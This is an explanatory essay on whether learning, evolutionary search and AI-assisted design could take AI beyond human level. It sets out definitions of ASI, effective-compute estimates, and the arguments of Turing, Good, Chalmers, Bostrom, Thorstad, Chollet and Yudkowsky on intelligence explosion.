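# From learning, evolution and AI-assisted design to superhuman AI: how plausible the path is

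## What is being extrapolated, and what counts as beyond human

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of people. People who argue that it could appear extrapolate from processes that already improve AI systems. They usually name three: learning from data and experience, a search over designs that resembles biological evolution, and the use of AI to design better AI. Informed people disagree about whether these processes can take AI past the human level, how far and how quickly, partly because they use the same words for different things.

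### Three processes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by adjusting weights. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of a network influences another, and a large model has many billions of them. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of human-written text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The training procedure computes an error from the probability the network gave to the actual next word, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 2 bits if the probability was 1/4 and 1 bit if it was 1/2. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes several later rounds of fine-tuning, many of them on artificial tasks where the model tries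 something and receives a reward for success. Over the past year these later rounds have started to match or overtake the first stage in the computation they use. The weights then stay fixed once the model is in use.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary search to whole programs. It maintains a population of them and improves it "through a loop that mimics natural selection" (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps for a program that computes on encrypted data. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is an automatic test that scores candidates. The system draws programs from its database, and a language model proposes changes to them. The system then compiles, scores and ranks the changed programs, and returns only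 the best correct ones to the database for the next round. It also preserves some variety in length and complexity so that the search does not settle too early on copies of one idea. The language model's weights do not change during this process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods that retrain a model on the problem at hand.

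The clearest small example of AI-assisted design comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with every model release its staff give the new Claude a program that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the program as fast as it can while still passing the original's correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative than the figure itself. Training code for a small model is the same sort of thing as training code for Claude's successor, but the successor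 is a far larger project.

The processes overlap in practice. The language model inside AlphaEvolve learned to program through training, and Claude in the speed test repeatedly rewrites code, runs it and times it, which is a simple search. All of the processes also depend on something that scores the result, whether a prediction error, an evaluator or a timer with correctness checks.

### What "beyond human" means

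Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system roughly as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains. Under this definition, AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, are not ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single ASI could consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

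They also give a concrete standard for ASI. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology and books of 2010, because experts with unlimited technology could first build an ASI and then let it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as beyond them. A system as good as a human expert at everything, but no better, would fall between AGI and ASI on this scale. Much of what people loosely call superhuman AI would not meet this standard.

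Behind these informal definitions stands a formal measure that two of the report's co-authors proposed almost twenty years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The formula adds up the reward the agent can expect in every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler tasks. Here μ is a task together with its surroundings, V is the expected total reward (at most 1), and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

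IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess is one task with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward.

Nobody can compute the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also change with the idealised computer used to measure program length, and Legg and Hutter do not know how high a human would score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many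 environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor (prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify the weights. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many tasks, but the objection is still a good reason not to treat the score as neutral.

Genewein and colleagues don't use the measure literally, but take from it the idea of a continuum of intelligence. The continuum runs up to AIXI, an ideal agent that has the maximum score by definition and that no computer could run exactly. This gives "more intelligent than people" a meaning, but doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a system.

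Two systems with the same average score can have very different strengths, so a single number is also an incomplete measure of ability. Today's language models take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, which no person could do. They remain weak at continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning, partly because developers give them fixed weights, so they do not keep learning from their work as a new employee would. Anthropic finds a similar split in research, where Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals. Systems therefore won't reach "human level" at a single moment. Genewein and colleagues expect that a system will already be superhuman at many tasks by the time it matches the median person at its weakest ones.

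### Effective compute

Forecasts of AI progress often rest on effective compute, the amount of computation used, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms turn it into performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three rates. The computation that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades as chips have improved. Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of about 3 a year, which means that each year developers need about a third as much computation to reach the same performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The yearly figures in the table are theirs, and the last column compounds them.

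| Factor | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5× | about 58× |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5× | about 9,500× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | about 59,000× |
| All three multiplied | 11.25× | about 32 billion× |
| Rounded figure of Genewein and colleagues | 10× | 10 billion× |

With a ten-billion-fold increase, every copy of an AI system that can run today could hypothetically become ten billion copies, more than there are people on Earth. But small errors in a yearly rate compound over a decade. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would make the ten-year increase about 33-trillion-fold. They also consider what happens if investment stops growing. Better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in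 ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computation today would then cost just under $1,000.

These numbers measure effective compute, which is an input, rather than intelligence. Even the algorithmic part of effective compute only measures how much less computation is needed to repeat a known result. The 3-fold rate is based on the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable figure for language. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Neither figure shows what ten billion times the input would achieve at levels that no system has yet reached.

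Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how capability could grow if effective compute keeps increasing tenfold each year. At one extreme, each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount of capability, so ten years would add ten equal steps. At the other, capability grows in proportion to effective compute, so it also increases tenfold each year. They consider it impossible for now to say definitively how capability will grow with effective compute, and the measured trends in capability also have problems.

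### Five claims that often run together

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual term for AI-assisted design applied to AI itself. Genewein and colleagues use it for a process in which AI helps with AI research and development, producing better AI systems that then help more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both a system that edits its own files and a system that builds an entirely new one. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. Cunningham and colleagues complain, with reason, that authors use the term inconsistently; on its loosest definition it could fit almost any technology in history. Genewein and colleagues' broad definition has the advantage of leaving open whether people stop being involved and whether the gains continue.

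That still leaves several different claims about where the loop and the other processes lead:

1. Superhuman AI is possible. Some machine could clear the bar above. This is a claim about physics and computation, and it does not make the machine all-powerful: an experiment on a living organism would still take as long as the organism takes.

2. These processes can reach it. A machine might be possible and yet lie beyond anything that training, evolutionary search or AI-assisted design can find. Much here depends on how far the methods may change and still count as the same ones. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe is insufficient even for AGI. They regard continual learning and several other missing pieces as extensions of the recipe, where a sceptic might call them new inventions.

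3. AI-assisted design feeds back on itself. In a weak form this is already true, since Claude writes code at the company that builds the next Claude. It is also less remarkable than it sounds, because most technologies arguably help to improve themselves somewhere along the line.

4. The rise would be fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Feedback alone delivers neither. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in the models of Cunningham and colleagues it may fail to follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input to the loop runs short.

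5. It will happen whatever anyone does. This is a claim about human choices as much as about technology. Anthropic, which thinks full RSI could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, says in the same breath that it is "not inevitable", and it wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. AlphaGo shows that a machine can be superhuman at one game, which slightly supports the first claim and has almost no bearing on the fourth. The 52-fold speed-up supports the third, but a loop can exist even if each cycle brings a smaller improvement than the last.

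People hold three main views on these claims. Those who think that nothing stops progress at the human level accept that superhuman AI is possible, that the three processes can reach it and that AI-assisted design feeds back on itself, but they disagree about speed. Those who expect gains above the human level to run into limits can accept that superhuman AI is possible, that the feedback exists and even that the processes get some way past people, but they reject the fast rise. Those who think present methods do not lead to superhuman AI can still accept that it is possible, but they reject the claim that the three processes can reach it, at least for the methods now in use. A person can hold any of these views without believing that superhuman AI is inevitable.

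## The view that nothing stops progress at the human level

On this view, the human level is one point on a scale that continues upward, and whatever brings machines to that point will probably take them past it. The case for this view has grown over 75 years, from early versions about a single machine that learns or designs to the most recent version, about millions of copies of a machine no smarter than a person.

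### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) thought that a computer would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers could finish the job in fifty years if they never threw any work away, but Turing wanted a faster method.

Alan Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped this would make it easy to program.

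Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the procedure would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure whether a change helps, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. An experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can also choose a change that is likely to cure it, whereas mutations in evolution are random.

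Turing's proposal already outlines learning and a search over designs. He also saw that a teacher would often have little idea what was happening inside the machine, and that rewards and punishments alone would teach it very slowly, because each one conveys so little information. A pupil therefore needs another channel, such as language. Developers now train language models first on text and later on rewards, which fits his advice.

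Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people as equals in all purely intellectual fields. He came closest to suggesting that they might surpass people when he compared minds to a nuclear reactor. The disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away unless the reactor is above a critical size, in which case it keeps growing. Most human minds seemed to him subcritical, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but a few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, and admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

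### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the idea that a machine could take over the design work. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
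4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. Machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Good makes the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but it appears in the fuller extract on Bookmate, an online reading service.

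The claim that the machine could design something better than itself needs a little more support, which Chalmers (2010) gives in *The Singularity*. A machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Good compares his machine with "any man", and it takes large organisations to build advanced computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the company that built it. The ASI standard of Genewein and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the machine with large groups, but the argument then has to start from a much more capable machine.

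Good calls an intelligence explosion unquestionable, but it is the step that most needs an argument. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, it depends on a first AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on, with no guarantee that the improvements stay large.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that opponents would have to identify the premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers then argues:

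1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

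Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI is achievable is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to do it much faster. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

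The premise that AI will lead to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't an extendible method, because nobody knows how to do it "better" so that every child turns out to be a genius.

Copying a human brain has a similar problem. The goal of a brain emulation is to match the original, so once the match is good enough, further accuracy doesn't make the copy more intelligent. An emulation could still help indirectly, for example if researchers modified it or ran many emulated scientists on fast hardware, but some other method would have to provide the extra intelligence. Learning and artificial evolution don't have this built-in end point, since researchers can improve either kind of algorithm or run it for longer. Today's language models fall in between,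 because part of their training is imitation.

Chalmers finds it possible but implausible that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they are at a local peak with no easy path upward, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to the upper limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+.

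**From AI+ to AI++.** Here Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, it can create a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Write G for intelligence, n for the generation and δ for the ratio between the first machine and its human creators. The thesis then gives

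$$G_{n+1} \ge \delta\, G_n, \qquad \delta > 1$$

After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if δ is 1.1 and seven if δ is 2.

Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even endless generations would then add only about 21% in total. Both series start with the same 10% improvement, so we can't tell from one successful round of AI-assisted design which series we are in.

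Chalmers's positive evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing could help to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment and doesn't show whether the next increase in ability would improve results as much as the last. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

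The argument doesn't have to assume a single scale of intelligence. Another version requires only that one ability, such as programming, helps create systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities improve along with it. This version better fits today's systems, whose abilities are uneven, but it has a weakness too, because a system could keep getting better at programming without getting much better at, say, resolving social problems.

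### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or AI+ systems might see no benefit in creating successors. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

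A critic writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, took the clause to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion trivial. Chalmers rules out that reading. If the proportionality thesis is false, for example, that is a failed premise, not a defeater. The clause still weakens the conclusion because, as the philosopher Jesse Prinz points out in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters (Prinz 2013).

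Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource shortages could count either as defeaters or as evidence that the capacity was never there. If a lack of chips or electricity is a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if a shortage prevents AI++ from ever arriving. A forecast should therefore account for whether there will be enough resources.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), offered a simple way to think about speed:

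$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each unit of improvement takes. If a company doubles its effort but each improvement takes twice as much effort as before, progress continues at the same speed.

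Once AI does most of the design work, making it more intelligent also increases optimisation power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Good's argument gives a reason to expect more design ability, but it doesn't show that the remaining improvements will be easy enough. The formula doesn't settle this, because it defines optimisation power and recalcitrance without measuring them. Later economic models replace it with growth equations that researchers can compare with data.

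### The advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues think it "unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near human intelligence", at least for groups of AI systems. Much of their argument rests on ordinary differences between computers and brains, and that part would hold even if no machine ever designed a better machine.

Unlike a person, an AI system can use more computation to read and write faster, take more reasoning steps in a given time, or explore more possibilities in parallel. Its working memory can also grow far beyond a person's. It isn't tied to one body, so its operators can pause it, back it up or move it to a better computer.

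Copying may matter more than any of these. It takes decades to raise and educate a human expert, and the expertise dies with the person. The operators of an AI system can copy everything it has learned along with its code, start thousands of copies when they need them and stop them afterwards. The copies can also share experience directly. During training, each copy can calculate how its experience should change the weights, and all of them can adopt the average of those changes. People, by contrast, have to put what they have learned into words, which others then have to learn from.

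These advantages grow as computers improve, while brains stay much the same. Digital computers also have disadvantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general concepts because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines may not face the same pressure. Training on human text seems to give models many of these concepts anyway, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

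### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways progress could continue after AGI. More than one could happen at once, and progress on one could help the others.

| Pathway | How it could lead to ASI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computation, larger models and more data | How much capability each increase in scale adds |
| New algorithms | Researchers find designs or training methods that differ greatly from today's | Breakthroughs, and the obstacles they bring, are hard to predict |
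| Groups of agents | Many AGI systems divide up the work, as companies and markets do | How abilities emerge in large groups |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Whether gains explode, run out quickly or do something in between |

Recursive self-improvement takes three forms in their account. In the first, AI produces better code, chips or model designs for its successors. In the second, the design stays the same but the data improves. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play this way by searching for good moves, learning from the results, and using its improved judgement to search better. In the third, AI systems specialise, which makes them more efficient and frees resources for still more systems. Their account leaves open whether specialisation will matter much for AI, since today's groups of AI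 systems gain mostly from working in parallel.

### Millions of copies at the human level

The strongest argument in Genewein and colleagues assumes, pessimistically, that individual AI systems reach AGI and then stop improving, while effective compute keeps growing. Developers could then run more and more copies, perhaps millions within a few years, and run each one faster. The copies could organise themselves into research groups, companies or markets. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI, even though no single copy would exceed human level.

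The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become a million in a little over two years.

The amount of labour would not stop a million copies from meeting the standard for ASI in the previous section. If 50,000 human experts work for ten years, they put in 500,000 years of work, and an ASI would have to do better in about one year. A million copies running at human speed would put in a million years of work in that time, twice as much as the experts. If each copy ran ten times faster than a person, 100,000 copies would do the same.

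The quality of AGI's work could limit progress. AGI means only median human ability, and a million average people couldn't replace 50,000 physicists. This problem is partly avoidable, because the first AGI won't be average at everything, and its developers could train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it. But if individual systems have stopped improving, there may be subjects that none of them can master.

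The copies also have to divide the work. This is easy for some problems, such as checking a million candidate drugs against a database, but harder when each idea depends on the one before. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, while human groups benefit from the variety of their members. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question which problems large groups of AGI systems could solve, and whether these include most research and development or only a narrow set of tasks.

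In a related argument about speed, Chalmers considers a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. But speed and numbers help most where thinking is the slow part. The actual project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have shortened that work much less.

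### Which premises carry the weight

Even firm sceptics accept much of this case. By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 commentaries on his paper rejected an intelligence explosion outright, but four of those did not really engage with his premises. McDermott did engage with them. He agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible, and was willing to allow for hundreds of AI+ systems, but he doubted AI++.

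The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord objected more generally that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that AI++ may not require a more powerful class. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that people are near the top of it.

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, and whether the step can be repeated. Chalmers thinks his argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the assumption of sustained growth.

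A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody that shows the problem with Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI designers have more freedom because they can change the hardware and the learning algorithm as well as the lessons. This is a good reason to expect AI design to go further than teaching, but it relies on facts about computers, not on the form of Good's argument.

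Repeated improvement also requires more than design ability. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and that factories would need time to make better chips. But Chalmers's argument requires the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

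The argument from copies requires enough computation and problems that large groups can divide among their members. It does not depend on the proportionality thesis or a long series of redesigns, so someone who rejects Good's intelligence explosion can still expect AI to pass the human level. The pace would depend on the supply of chips and electricity and on the efficiency of algorithms.

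## The view that gains above the human level run into limits

People who hold this view accept that machines can outperform humans, perhaps by a wide margin. They doubt that improvement would become runaway, or that a much more intelligent machine could achieve any goal. Researchers who take superintelligence seriously often agree that its power would have limits. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the planet's climate.

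Academics seem more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies that build the largest models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found this difference in interviews held in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, though both groups agreed that recursive improvement was possible. The difference is weak evidence for or against explosive growth, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and because company researchers know more about unpublished results but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

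### Thorstad on the growth premise

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that self-improving machines would go through a long period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He objects that defenders of this claim assume the growth, which is the part that most needs evidence.

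The growth would have to be very fast. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

Two assumptions are enough to produce those figures. One is that the machine starts out contributing as much design effort as the people working on it, and that its effort then rises in proportion to its intelligence I, which is 1 at the start. The other is that each gain becomes easier as the machine improves, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom's formula then becomes

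$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,(1 + I)\,I$$

The 1 in the brackets is the human effort. The constant k is about 0.0385 per month, which would make intelligence double every 18 months if people did all the work. In the table, only the assumption about recalcitrance changes.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance… | Growth equation | Intelligence after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | k(1 + I)I | infinite |
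| stays constant | k(1 + I) | 3 |
| rises in proportion to I | k(1 + I)/I | about 2.1 |

All three versions start at the same speed, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom supports the version in which it falls by claiming that machine capacity has doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad rejects both parts of this claim. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. Effort wasn't constant either, because chip makers had to keep expanding their research to maintain the pace.

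He finds Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person equally weak. The example comes from the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

Thorstad then gives five general reasons to expect growth to slow, starting with the burden of proof. An improbable claim needs strong evidence, and a record of fast growth isn't enough. In 1960, a model of world population extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026, but the population is now a little over 8 billion. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that reaches infinity in finite time, is a strong assumption, and that growth in finite systems usually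 follows an S-shaped curve. But nobody knows where growth from automated AI research would level off. It could do so well short of Thorstad's singularity and still pass the standard of tens of thousands of experts.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty is in the problem, not in who works on it. This seems right, but it leaves open how much harder ideas get and whether many more researchers could make up for it.

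Bottlenecks are the third reason. If one-tenth of a process can't run faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. This limit holds for a fixed process, but a designer may find a way to do without the slow part, and even a tenfold speed-up would be a big change in AI research.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same area produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around these obstacles, but expects growth to slow while they look. This is a good argument against endless growth, but it is much less informative about where growth would stop.

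The last reason is that performance grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker player. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related point that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single ordering to measure it on. This counts against predictions of exponential growth in intelligence, and also against Thorstad's claim that it has grown only linearly.

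Thorstad makes the argument again in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a later episode of the Into AI Safety podcast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds some new mathematical support, finding that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

### Chollet on brains and civilisation

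François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He saw a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, other people and the tools of a civilisation. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak, and that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but thought that AI would be no more able than a single person to build its own superior alone.

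Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from what they call "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

Chollet's main evidence is the history of science, which he discusses in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to computers and the internet, which speed up further discoveries. Yet progress has stayed roughly steady while the people and money used have grown exponentially. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the major discoveries of the past century or so and found no rise in their total significance per year. Chollet expects the same of self-improving AI. He compares it to an engine that pushes itself harder the more it accelerates but still reaches a top speed in air, because friction grows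 too. He calls this an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He repeatedly asks whether Chollet's arguments would also have ruled out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, and even the cleverest can't build a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. He also argues that all human brains share nearly the same design, so we can't infer from the differences between them what another design could do.

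Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule devised by Laplace puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, this rule would be no better than guessing. But if coins can be biased, its estimates soon approach the actual bias, whatever that is. A person is more general still, because they can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Our world has many regularities of this kind, so one learner can be more general than another, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general learners possible.

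Yudkowsky's best example against Chollet is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started without human games and surpassed the whole human tradition of Go after three days of playing against itself. He sees no sharp line between this and learning to do science. But one important difference is that a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer and always knows who won, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment and then argue about the result.

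Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much brains matter in AI research. Chollet claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have only ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. It is hard to believe that progress wouldn't speed up at all, but his figure also implies that bottlenecks would cancel out most of the gain in thinking speed.

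They disagree less about science than the tone of the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been steady rather than accelerating. He blames human bureaucracies and the fact that every new person has to learn everything from scratch, which copies of an AI would not have to do. He also argues that growth can be extreme even if it eventually stops, just as a supernova is extremely hot without being infinitely hot.

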